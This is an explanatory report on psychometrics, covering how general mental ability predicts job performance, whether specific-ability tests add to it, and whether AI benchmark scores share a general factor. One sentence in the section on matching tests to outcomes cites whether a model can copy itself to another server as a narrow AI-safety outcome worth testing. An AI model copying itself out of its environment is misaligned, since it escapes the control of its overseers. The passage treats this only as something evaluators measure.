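Studies that measure performance only with hands-on tests avoid the overlap with written tests. The National Research Council reported correlations between hands-on performance and the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a composite of the mathematical and verbal parts of the entrance battery, for 23 jobs across the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The correlation was positive in every job, with a median of .26, or .38 after correction for range restriction. The corrected figures ranged from .13 for vehicle mechanics to .67 for specialists in aircraft communications. Small samples probably account for some of that spread.

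Cucina and Hayes gathered evidence comparing hands-on tests or work simulations with supervisor ratings. One set of figures comes from studies that Hunter analysed in 1983, separate from the General Aptitude Test Battery data behind his better-known estimate. The others come from a meta-analysis of reasoning tests. All the figures below are corrected for criterion unreliability but not for range restriction.

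| Predictor | Hands-on test or work simulation | Supervisor ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GMA (Hunter's data) | .49 | .27 |
| Quantitative reasoning | .53 | .26 |
| Verbal reasoning | .42 | .19 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | .36 | .14 |
| Logic-based reasoning | .51 | .22 |

In every row, the first coefficient is at least about twice the second. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern is consistent across predictors and Hunter's figures alone cover more than 3,000 people for each criterion. However, the two columns draw on partly different studies, and the work simulations were less realistic than a hands-on test.

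Cucina and Hayes conclude that validity coefficients for objective measures of performance are still near .51, Schmidt and Hunter's famous estimate. That looks slightly high for a general score. A more recent meta-analysis by Cucina, covering four branches of the US military, found .44 for the Armed Forces Qualification Test. The National Research Council's median of .38 would rise to about .45 if all the hands-on tests had the same reliability, .72, as one it describes for Navy machinists. A range of .40 to .50 seems reasonable.

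Hands-on performance also combines different skills. Marine riflemen took a series of tests covering the main duties of their job, and researchers correlated each result with a general technical score from the entrance battery. The correlation was .51 for navigating on land, .38 for tactical measures, .13 for firing a rifle and .02 for throwing hand grenades. The grenade and rifle scores were less reliable than the navigation scores, but the gap remained large after correcting for this, with correlations of .60 for navigation, .19 for the rifle and .04 for grenades. The rifle test made up a quarter of a Marine's total score. Giving it less weight and navigation more would have made general ability look like a better predictor of a rifleman's performance, even if every rifleman had performed exactly the same on each test.

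Military data suggest that ability still matters after people gain experience on the job. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024), in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, analysed 10,088 people in 31 military occupations and found that the relation between test scores and job-specific performance barely changed with time in service. In the National Research Council's data, hands-on scores rose with experience in every ability group, but people in the top group performed slightly better in their first year than people in the bottom group did after more than three years. Those figures compare different people at each stage, so they could partly reflect who chose to stay in the military.

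### What do supervisors' ratings measure?

Performance ratings agree only weakly with hands-on tests. In nine Army jobs, ratings of job-specific performance correlated .18 to .28 with hands-on scores, while written tests of job knowledge correlated .35 to .57 with those scores. Cucina and Hayes found a similar result in six studies with 2,991 people, where supervisor ratings correlated .20 with work simulations, or .35 after correcting for measurement error and range restriction.

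The National Research Council calls a criterion deficient if it leaves out important parts of the job, and contaminated if it includes things that are not part of the job. Cucina and Hayes argue that supervisor ratings have both faults. Supervisors may see little of an employee's work, have personal biases or use badly designed rating forms, and their ratings may not reflect what the employee knows about the job. If so, the correlation between general mental ability and ratings may be low because the ratings are poor, not because ability matters little.

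Correcting for criterion unreliability does not resolve this objection. If two supervisors gave the same employees high ratings because they liked them, the ratings would be reliable but would still be a poor measure of skill.

Sackett and colleagues read the same evidence differently, and on their reading the hands-on test is the deficient criterion. They think most soldiers will do their best during a short, observed test, so hands-on tests measure maximum performance. The tests cannot show whether a soldier works carefully on an ordinary day. Ratings may capture this better. The National Research Council considered ratings a poor substitute for hands-on tests, but thought they might reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which hands-on tests do not assess.

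Cucina and Hayes question whether hands-on tests bring out maximum effort. Researchers often tell participants that their results will be used only for research, which gives them less reason to try hard. Cucina and Hayes also point out that personality predicted core technical proficiency in Project A, with a coefficient of .26, and argue that it should have mattered less if everyone had been making a full effort. But by their own account, the proficiency score included ratings as well as test results, which weakens this second argument because personality could have affected the score through the ratings.

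They find it paradoxical that reasoning tests had a validity coefficient of .27 for shooting a handgun at a stationary target, in a sample of 14,892 people, when the recent estimate for overall job performance is only .23. It would be strange if thinking mattered more to shooting than to work in general, but the lower figure could have another explanation. A shooting score is an objective result from a short test, while an overall job rating covers months of work and depends on a supervisor's opinion, and either difference could lower the coefficient.

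Comparing hands-on tests with ratings cannot settle the dispute, because the two differ in how much effort people make, which parts of the job they cover and how researchers score them. A better study would measure the same task in the same way during a test and during everyday work, for example by comparing a cashier's scanning speed in a timed trial with their speed over an ordinary month. Cucina and Hayes cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Huang and colleagues that comes closer to this. It looked at how well people apply their training at work and found that GMA was the best predictor specifically for maximum performance, which supports the distinction Sackett and colleagues make.

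Project A also gives Cucina and Hayes some support. If the ratings mainly reflected effort and dependability, a personality test should have predicted them well, but its correlation with them was only .18. Much of what the ratings had in common was therefore unrelated to either ability or measured personality. It could have been real differences in conduct that the personality test missed, or favouritism and other errors that supervisors and peers shared.

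### Ability and misconduct

Psychologists call theft, absenteeism, rule-breaking and similar acts counterproductive work behaviour. Some expected people with higher general mental ability to do less of it, perhaps because they better foresee the consequences. According to *Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior*, early studies gave this idea some support, but a later meta-analysis found no relation between general mental ability and such behaviour.

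*A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh, 2014) notes that earlier conclusions about GMA rested largely on task or overall performance, so it examines misconduct and voluntary helpfulness separately. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, ability was the best predictor of task performance and about as good as personality at predicting helpfulness, but personality was far better at predicting misconduct.

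The results for misconduct also depended on who reported it. People with higher ability admitted to as much misconduct as anyone else, but supervisors and other observers reported less of it. People with higher ability may have been better at hiding it, supervisors may have given good workers the benefit of the doubt, or some people may have lied in the surveys. If able employees are better at hiding misconduct, a company that counts only the incidents it discovers could wrongly conclude that its ability test selects honest people.

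Sackett and colleagues suggest revisiting the comparison between task performance and other outcomes, since earlier meta-analyses may have corrected too much for range restriction. Doing so is unlikely to change the finding on self-reported misconduct, because the standard correction leaves a correlation of zero unchanged and has little effect on one close to zero.

Ability may still matter in combination with personality. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability*, Harris studied stability, a broad trait that combines conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. People low in these traits tend to commit more misconduct, and in two studies Harris found that this tendency was strongest among people with low GMA. Higher ability may therefore keep some people from misbehaving, even though ability alone predicts misconduct poorly.

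The US Army has tried letting personality make up for a lower ability score. *Army Adds New Test for Incoming Soldiers*, from the Association of the United States Army, describes a three-year pilot open to as many as 6,000 applicants a year. Applicants who scored slightly below average on the ability test, from 45 to 49, could avoid the usual consequences of that score if they placed in the top half on a personality test. Army data had suggested that highly motivated recruits performed better than expected from their ability scores and had fewer disciplinary incidents.

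### Integrity tests and the problem of faking

Employers who worry about misconduct can use an integrity test, which typically asks applicants about their attitudes to dishonesty, their past conduct or related personality traits. Sackett and colleagues estimate its average validity coefficient for overall job performance, not misconduct alone, at .31, the same as their 2022 estimate for GMA. When they combined six selection methods, the integrity test received slightly more weight than the ability test. With the older estimates, the ability test had received more than twice as much weight as the integrity test.

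Results vary more for integrity tests than for tests of general mental ability. The standard deviation across studies is .20, compared with .14 for general mental ability, so the 80% range for integrity tests is wider, from .05 to .57.

Applicants can also fake their answers. An applicant who has stolen from an employer can deny it, but can only guess at a problem they cannot solve on an ability test. Faking makes a test predict less well when some applicants exaggerate more than others. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and the test would predict just as well.

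Suppose an integrity test would have a validity coefficient of .31 if everyone answered honestly, but applicants inflate their scores by amounts that vary as much as the honest scores do. If faking is unrelated to integrity and performance, the coefficient falls to .22. If the least honest applicants tend to fake most, so that faking and integrity correlate −.5, it falls to about .16. These are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of how much applicants fake.

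Current employees who take a test for research have less reason to fake their answers than job applicants do. Sackett and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for differences between studies, and note that many meta-analyses do not separate the two groups. An average that includes many studies of current employees could therefore overstate how well an integrity test works in hiring.

Misconduct shows the difference between ability and conduct more clearly than the comparison of ratings with hands-on tests does. Most employees are able to arrive late or take something home from work, so skill has little to do with who does it. GMA correlates around .40 to .50 with performance on hands-on tests but has almost no relation to the misconduct people admit to. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that someone can learn and do the main tasks of a job, but not that they will behave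 well. How strongly ability affects everyday work is less certain, because researchers still disagree about how much of that work supervisors' ratings capture.

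## Do tests of specific abilities add to a general score?

A general score predicted how well Marine riflemen navigated on land but hardly predicted how well they threw grenades. An employer who needs a particular skill might therefore also want to test for it. Whether the extra test improves the forecast depends on how well it predicts performance and how much it overlaps with the general score. Tests of verbal and mathematical ability overlap so much with general mental ability (GMA) that they often add very little. Tests that overlap less can add more, but estimates of the gain differ widely.

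### How much can a second test add?

Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction from adding a second predictor to the first. Researchers usually measure it in explained variance, the share of the differences in an outcome that the predictors account for. With one predictor, this share is the square of the validity coefficient, so a general score with a coefficient of .50 explains 25% of the variance in job performance. With two predictors, weighted to give the best possible forecast, it is:

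*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Here *r*₁ is the validity coefficient of the general score, *r*₂ is that of the specific test, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores.

Suppose an employer already uses a general score with a validity coefficient of .50 and is considering adding a test of either mathematics or visual speed. The figures are invented, but an overlap of .80 with the general score is realistic for a mathematics test.

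| Specific test | Validity coefficient | Correlation with general score | Variance explained by both | Gain over general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | .45 | .80 | 25.7% | 0.7 points |
| Visual speed | .35 | .30 | 29.4% | 4.4 points |

The mathematics test predicts performance better by itself than the speed test does, but it adds less than a sixth as much to the general score's prediction. If the mathematics test measured nothing relevant beyond the general score, it would still correlate .50 × .80 = .40 with performance, and its actual correlation is only slightly higher. The same calculation for the speed test gives .15, far below its actual correlation of .35.

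Even the larger gain only slightly improves a forecast about one person. On a rating scale with a standard deviation of 10, adding the speed test reduces the standard deviation of the forecast errors from 8.7 to 8.4.

The same formula applies to a general AI score and a benchmark of one skill, with all three correlations measured on AI models.

### The case for "not much more than g"

Psychologists once expected much more from tests of specific abilities than they do now. In 1928 Clark Hull proposed combining tests of abilities such as mechanical, quantitative and verbal skill, with different weights for different jobs. *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* (Kell and Lang, 2017) describes how this idea grew into specific aptitude theory and influenced the test batteries of the US military and the US Employment Service. In 1974 the psychologist Edwin Ghiselli wrote that Spearman's general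 factor, which psychologists call *g*, was "gone with the wind".

Malcolm Ree and his colleagues challenged this view between 1991 and 1994 in a series of papers whose titles included the phrase "not much more than g". They studied large samples of military personnel who had taken the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the US military's entrance test. They calculated a general score from the battery, used it to predict success in training or at work, and found that the rest of the information in the battery improved the prediction very little. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites 2022 work by Ree and Carretta for the same conclusion.

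People who do well on the tests closest to a job tend to do well on the other tests too, so swapping one test for another often changes little. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, describe a 2009 study that combined ASVAB subtests in several ways. The combinations had different content but very similar validity coefficients.

Murphy (2017), in *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?*, accepts that general measures are usually the best choice for an employer who wants a reasonable forecast in almost any job. He writes that "if predictive efficiency is the goal, it will be hard to consistently beat g." But he thinks the "not much more than g" papers discouraged research on specific abilities too soon.

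One problem is that the ASVAB's subtests had little chance of adding anything to a general score. Nye and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis in which all but two of them correlated more than .79 with a single general factor, and the military has since dropped those two. The remaining subtests are therefore much like the mathematics test in the example above.

Ree's method may also have favoured the general score. His team used the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. This sum includes some of what is unique to each test as well as what the tests share. Nye and colleagues argue that this method therefore attributes variance to the general factor that belongs to specific abilities.

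Poor measurement of the specific abilities could have the same effect. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* (2019), a review of a journal's special issue on the subject, points out that many studies measure each specific ability with three tests or fewer. For example, a verbal score based only on synonyms and antonyms leaves out reading comprehension, so it might predict performance badly even if verbal ability mattered a great deal.

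### Why two analyses of the same data disagree

Researchers who study incremental validity usually enter GMA into their calculation first and the specific abilities afterwards. This order credits GMA with all the variance it can explain, including variance that a specific test could have explained equally well, and credits the specific test only with what is left.

Relative importance analysis divides the shared variance among the predictors. One version, called dominance analysis, averages the credit a predictor gets across the different orders in which a researcher could enter it. Here are the results for the general score and the mathematics test from the earlier example:

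| Method | General score | Mathematics test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General score entered first | 25.0% | 0.7% | 25.7% |
| Mathematics test entered first | 5.4% | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Average of the two orders | 15.2% | 10.5% | 25.7% |

The rows divide the credit differently, but the total is the same in each because the forecasts are the same. An employer who already has the general score would gain only 0.7 points by adding the mathematics test, even though the test looks important in the last row.

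Kell and Lang review three studies in which the choice of method changed the conclusion. In 2010 Lang and other colleagues combined German data on a test battery that employers often use for administrative jobs, which measures seven specific abilities. When general mental ability (GMA) was entered first, it explained 19% of the variance in job performance, and the specific abilities added 4.4%. Relative importance analysis divided the same 23.4% differently, assigning 4.5% to verbal comprehension, 4.2% to GMA, 3.8% to number ability, 3.6% to reasoning and the rest to the other four abilities.

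Much of GMA's fall from 19% to 4.2% comes from dividing the same variance among eight overlapping predictors. The 0.3-point gap between verbal comprehension and GMA is too small to show that verbal ability matters more. Their order also depended on the job, with GMA first in highly complex jobs and verbal comprehension first in simple ones.

The two methods can differ on which specific ability is most useful. According to Nye and colleagues, a subtest related to visual processing added the most to GMA in the 2010 data, while each of the others added less than one point. Yet relative importance analysis assigned only 1.5% to spatial ability, ranking it sixth of the eight predictors. An ability that has little in common with the others receives little of the shared variance, but it may provide the most new information.

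In 2012 Lang and Bliese reanalysed Project A, the US Army study in which GMA strongly predicted soldiers' technical proficiency, using the published correlations for three measures of performance. GMA was the most important predictor when they entered it first, but when they used relative importance analysis, spatial ability ranked highest for core technical proficiency and general soldiering. This is plausible because many Army jobs involve mechanical work.

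The third study, by Stanhope and Surface in 2014, compared ASVAB scores with a language aptitude test among military personnel who were learning a foreign language. In the relative importance analysis, the aptitude test was the best predictor of both course grades and performance in a spoken interview. But once GMA was included, all the narrower scores together added only 4% for grades and 2% for the interview.

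Reviewers disagree about how much of that small gain came from the aptitude test. Kell and Lang report that the test added nothing to the prediction once the specific ASVAB scores were included. Nye and colleagues report that the aptitude test, but not the specific ASVAB scores, improved on the prediction from GMA. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so the study is good evidence that the aptitude test predicted language learning but weak evidence that it added much to a general score.

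Kell and Lang regard both methods as legitimate and recommend entering GMA first when an employer already uses a GMA test. Relative importance analysis may help an employer choose among tests. An aerospace company might prefer a spatial test if it predicts about as well as a GMA test, because applicants can see how it relates to designing aircraft. AI evaluators usually have a general score before they consider a more specific test, so they need to know how much the specific test improves prediction beyond that score.

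### Tests that overlap less with general ability

Nye and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had found little incremental validity for specific abilities because they tested the wrong ones. They gathered 896 correlations between ability and performance from 201 samples, using only data collected since 1990. They classified the tests with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely accepted scheme that places 11 narrower abilities under general ability. They found job performance data for only six of the 11.

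The six abilities together added much more than in the earlier studies:

| Outcome | Variance explained by GMA | After adding six narrow abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of job tasks | 4% | 20% |
| Performance in training | 12% | 45% |
| Voluntary helpfulness | 1% | 10% |

Nye's team concluded that the abilities least correlated with GMA added the most to it. The next table shows a test of this, using the two-predictor formula and the team's average correlations from studies that measured task performance with ratings. GMA had a validity coefficient of .23 in those studies. The last column shows the gain from adding only that one ability to GMA.

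| Ability | Correlation with GMA | Validity coefficient | Calculated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | .52 | .33 | 6.1 points |
| Visual processing | .53 | .28 | 3.5 points |
| Processing speed | .53 | .31 | 4.9 points |
| Fluid reasoning (solving new problems) | .72 | .14 | 0.1 points |
| Reading and writing | .75 | .28 | 2.6 points |
| Quantitative knowledge | .85 | .33 | 6.5 points |

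Quantitative knowledge is the only one of the six abilities that doesn't fit the conclusion, because it overlaps most with GMA and still adds the most. It also had the largest positive weight for task performance when Nye and colleagues entered all six abilities after GMA. They attribute this at least partly to heavy overlap among the predictors, which can make small differences in their correlations produce large differences in their weights. In another analysis, which estimated GMA from what the six abilities had in common, general knowledge and processing speed had the largest effects on task performance, and quantitative knowledge had almost none.

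The pattern of gains is more convincing than their overall size. With all six abilities in the calculation, GMA's weight for task performance was −.77. Taken literally, this would mean people with higher general ability do their jobs worse than others with the same specific abilities. Adjusting for overlap among the predictors brought the weight to zero.

The gain may be partly due to how the team assembled its data. No single study measured everything, so the researchers took correlations between ability and performance from one set of studies and correlations among the abilities mostly from another. Of the 159 samples used for the second set of correlations, 135 came from a 1993 review of research on the structure of ability. Any mismatch between the two sets could distort the weights and exaggerate the gain.

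Studies of single jobs avoid this problem and also find that some narrow abilities help. Kell and Lang cite research on warehouse workers in which perceptual speed and accuracy improved on predictions from GMA. Nye and colleagues describe a 2020 study of Navy pilots in which a performance test explained an additional 8 to 10 percentage points of the variance in training success. That test covered visual processing, auditory processing and speed, but it also required physical coordination, so some of the gain may not have come from cognitive ability.

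### Does it help to match the test to the outcome?

Many psychologists believe that a predictor works best when it is about as broad as the outcome it predicts. This could explain why specific tests added so little in Ree's studies, which combined results from many jobs.

There is a statistical reason to expect such a pattern. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks. Performance on each depends on GMA, on a specific ability that matters only for that task, and on chance. GMA and the specific ability are unrelated, and each correlates .50 with performance on the task, so they predict it equally well. But when performance is averaged over all ten tasks, GMA correlates .88 with the average and each specific ability only .09. This is because GMA helps with every task, while each specific ability helps with only one, and the effects of chance largely cancel out.

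The evidence for matching specific abilities to specific outcomes is mixed. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* describes an analysis by Wee of test scores and grades from 219 German adolescents and young adults. General ability was the best predictor of overall school performance. Verbal reasoning was the best predictor of English grades in a relative importance analysis, but did not predict them in another analysis that controlled for general ability and overall school performance.

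Hough and Oswald (2023) give a clearer example from medical education in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*. A test that asked students to judge interpersonal situations predicted performance at medical schools that emphasised patient care, but not at schools that emphasised basic science. Hough and Oswald argue that differences in how closely tests match outcomes explain much of the variation in validity coefficients between studies.

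Nye and colleagues looked for the same effect across many occupations and did not find it. They checked whether each ability matched the job's requirements, using the original study's description or the three most important requirements in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Tests that matched the job had validity coefficients only .02 higher than other tests, a difference that was not statistically significant.

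This result does not rule out a benefit from matching. Nye's team matched tests to jobs, but the outcomes were broad measures such as overall task performance. An accountant's rating may reflect punctuality and clear writing as well as arithmetic, so an arithmetic test matches only part of it. The team could not find enough studies with narrower outcomes, such as performance on numerical tasks alone. Alternatively, matching may matter little because the abilities overlap so much. Kell and Lang consider the matching principle reasonable but call it "an empirical question" that only more data can answer.

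Some outcomes in AI safety are much narrower than a job rating, such as whether a model can copy itself to another server. For these outcomes, the example of the ten tasks suggests that a test of the skills involved could add more to a general score than it would in hiring. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a result from AI models, and it holds only if those skills vary partly independently of the general score.

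### Tests that sample the work

An employer can also test the work itself. Psychologists distinguish between signs, which are traits that should affect performance, and samples, which are examples of behaviour similar to the job. For a welder, a spatial ability test measures a sign, while joining two pieces of metal provides a sample.

Sackett and colleagues' 2022 estimates put several tests with job-specific content ahead of GMA:

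| Selection method | Average validity coefficient |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from past data | .38 |
| Work sample | .33 |
| GMA test | .31 |
| Situational judgement test | .26 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 |

Hough and Oswald think these methods do well because they measure the same knowledge, skills and behaviour that count as good performance. The ranking only partly supports this explanation. Work samples are the clearest case of a match, but their average is .02 above that of GMA tests, which is tiny compared with the variation among studies. Situational judgement tests, which ask applicants how they would handle problems at work, have a lower average than GMA tests.

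The high figure for structured interviews may also be partly due to a bias that interviewers and supervisors share. Hough and Oswald acknowledge that likeable people may do better both in interviews and in supervisors' ratings, which would help the interviews predict the ratings.

Still, the new estimates have changed which test seems the natural starting point. Schmidt and Hunter started from GMA and judged other methods by what they added to it. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, from the American personnel research organisation HumRRO, reports Sackett and colleagues' suggestion that structured interviews could replace GMA as the starting point. Given a correlation of .30 to .38 between interviews and ability tests, the two-predictor formula shows that a structured interview adds 11 to 12 percentage points of explained variance to a GMA test, while a GMA test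 adds only 3 to 4 to a structured interview.

Defenders of GMA can reply that many of these samples measure it indirectly. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* notes that verbal and reasoning abilities probably affect how well people do in some interviews. The argument is strongest for job knowledge tests. Nye and colleagues cite a theory in which GMA improves performance by helping people acquire knowledge and skills. If this is right, a job knowledge test partly measures what GMA has helped someone learn, and a researcher who enters that test before GMA will attribute some of GMA's effect to the test.

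How a person acquired their knowledge matters more for explaining performance than for predicting it. An employer hiring an experienced electrician wants to know what the electrician can do now, and a test of electrical knowledge may show this better than a general ability test, however the knowledge was acquired. The knowledge test would reveal little about an apprentice who has never wired a building, but the general score would help the employer judge how quickly the apprentice is likely to learn.

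## Do AI benchmark scores share a general factor?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the correlations tend to be higher than those among people's scores on ability tests. Researchers who analyse benchmark results therefore keep finding a strong general factor. They disagree about how many smaller factors accompany it, and nobody has established what causes it. The cause could be a single underlying ability, or developers could be improving many separate skills at the same time.

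### From a table of results to one number

A researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Correlating two columns shows whether the same models do well on both. If all the correlations are positive, a single dimension may summarise much of the table.

One way to find that dimension is principal component analysis, the method Ree's team used on the US military's entrance tests. If every pair of *n* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the total variance is:

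share = *r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

Twelve benchmarks with correlations of .73 give a share of 75%. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. With correlations of .43, it is 57% for four benchmarks and 44% for forty, so a high share from a few benchmarks is weaker evidence of a general factor than it seems.

Factor analysis instead divides each score into a part that the benchmarks share and a part specific to that benchmark:

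score = loading × general factor + specific part

If two benchmarks have loadings of .9 and .8 on the general factor, their predicted correlation is .9 × .8 = .72. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that factor analysis can assign errors from sources such as an odd answer format to the part of the score specific to that benchmark, while a principal component absorbs some of them.

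Neither method copes well with a table full of gaps, and most models have results on only a few benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this. They had 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill only about a fifth of the table. They assumed that each model has one capability value and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

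expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On the original scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-4 1.60. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 50%, 19% and 4%. Fitting adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. This can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

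This method assumes a single dimension instead of testing for one, but how well it fits the scores is a check on that assumption. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions explained an average of 81% of the variance in scores. The exceptions differed by developer. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

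Ho and colleagues also used the index to predict a measure outside the benchmarks, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. The index explained 85% of the variance, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The general score was therefore a better predictor than a typical single benchmark, at least across models that span several years of progress.

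### The first factor studies

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard, after discarding thousands of near-duplicates. Scores on the twelve tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of .73, compared with .45 to .50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

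Some of this difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, so random error did little to weaken the correlations. But even the six shortest tests had an average correlation of .63. The tests were also less varied than a good human battery. All were text-based, and three composites of general knowledge were nearly identical, correlating .98 or .99 with one another.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities under the general factor, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme of human abilities, but that model failed. They then tried parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in random data. It suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. To get an acceptable fit, they had to add a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

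Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different answer. Using 29 models and 27 tasks, they found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. A general factor could still underlie all three, because comprehension correlated .43 with language modelling and .51 with reasoning, according to Kearns. The sample was also very small for so many tasks, and the factor model's fit was below the usual standard.

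Epoch AI's analysis used newer benchmarks, including agent tasks and tests of vision. The first component captured about half the variance, with fairly similar positive weights on the benchmarks that contributed most. That share is approximate because Epoch filled gaps in its table with estimates from similar models. The second component was weak and separated Claude models from OpenAI's.

Other recent studies report higher shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which measures creativity in 83 models, one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance across six types of creative task.

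### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a general factor might only be an indirect measure of size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was .64, and it fell to .48 after subtracting the performance predicted by each model's size. Size therefore accounted for about a quarter of the average correlation, and the remaining correlation was about as strong as those among human ability tests.

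Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In a new model that adjusted for size, the largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But the new model also assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and scores. A version with the S-shaped relation but no adjustment for size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the S-shaped relation seems to have split the factor, rather than the adjustment for size.

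Size could also be a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation. If extra parameters make a model better at every task, controlling for size removes part of the ability the researcher wants to measure.

Kearns' predictions give another reason to doubt that the factor is only size. Kearns forecast the top fifth of scores on a benchmark task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using Kearns' factors. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but the other benchmark results clearly contained information about that task that size did not.

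*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong general factor, using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the same leaderboard. Larger models scored consistently higher on this factor. The contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture (4%) or the way it had been tuned for use (2%). Contributors use different data and training methods, so this effect isn't random error, but it can mislead someone who treats the leaderboard as a clean measure of ability.

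Correcting for such influences changed the overall ranking only moderately. The original and corrected ranks correlated .86, and about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% kept its place. This is a problem for evaluators, who usually care most about the strongest models.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that models have become more specialised since 2024. The evidence comes from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

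| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

The drop in the last row coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which may be far better at mathematics than at recalling facts, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. Several of these benchmarks were also becoming too easy for the best models, and correlations tend to fall when scores bunch near the maximum. When models from all periods were combined, the first component's share stayed above 90%, partly because newer models are better at everything.

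Krakauer also removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −.24. The negative average is mostly a mathematical result of removing the component, so it is weak evidence of trade-offs between skills. The component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to almost zero, which alone pushes the average correlation to about −.25. The positive correlations are more informative because they suggest two narrower groups of skills. Competition mathematics still correlated .59 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated .53 with programming.

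### Why studies count different numbers of factors

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest dimension's share | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | General factor and one narrower factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 results | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half | 1, with a borderline second |
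| Kearns, standard analysis | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |

The shares are not directly comparable, because some are percentages of all variance and others only of the variance that the tests share.

The number of factors found depends heavily on the rule for keeping them. Parallel analysis is stricter in small samples, where random numbers produce larger accidental dimensions. With 29 models and 27 tests, the largest dimension in random data would account for as much variance as about 3.5 average tests. With Kearns' 4,395 models and 19 tests, the figure is only about 1.1, so Kearns could detect much weaker factors. The looser Kaiser rule keeps every dimension that accounts for more variance than one average test. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study that used this rule together with a second threshold and found eight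 factors in only 60 models.

The factors found depend on the choice of models too. The ADeLe Team, which rates the abilities each test question requires, points out that factor analysis detects only abilities on which models differ. If every model in a sample writes grammatical English, grammar won't appear as a factor, however important it is. A skill that no model has yet won't appear either. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but a new generation of models can change which skills vary.

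The ADeLe Team's other objection is that benchmark sets cover too narrow a range of abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that represent the range of human abilities, while AI researchers mostly use whatever benchmarks are popular. The team says that Epoch's set, for example, consisted mainly of reasoning and mathematics. A set dominated by similar tests will produce a strong first factor that may not extend to other abilities. The creativity results widen the coverage a little, but they only show that creative tasks share a factor, which may not be the same one found in mathematics or coding.

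This is a serious objection to treating the general factor as a complete description of AI ability. The team also argues that models with such uneven skills can't have only one to three underlying capabilities. That argument is weaker, because a factor count is the number of main ways in which a particular set of models differs on a particular set of tests, and each model may still have hundreds of distinct skills.

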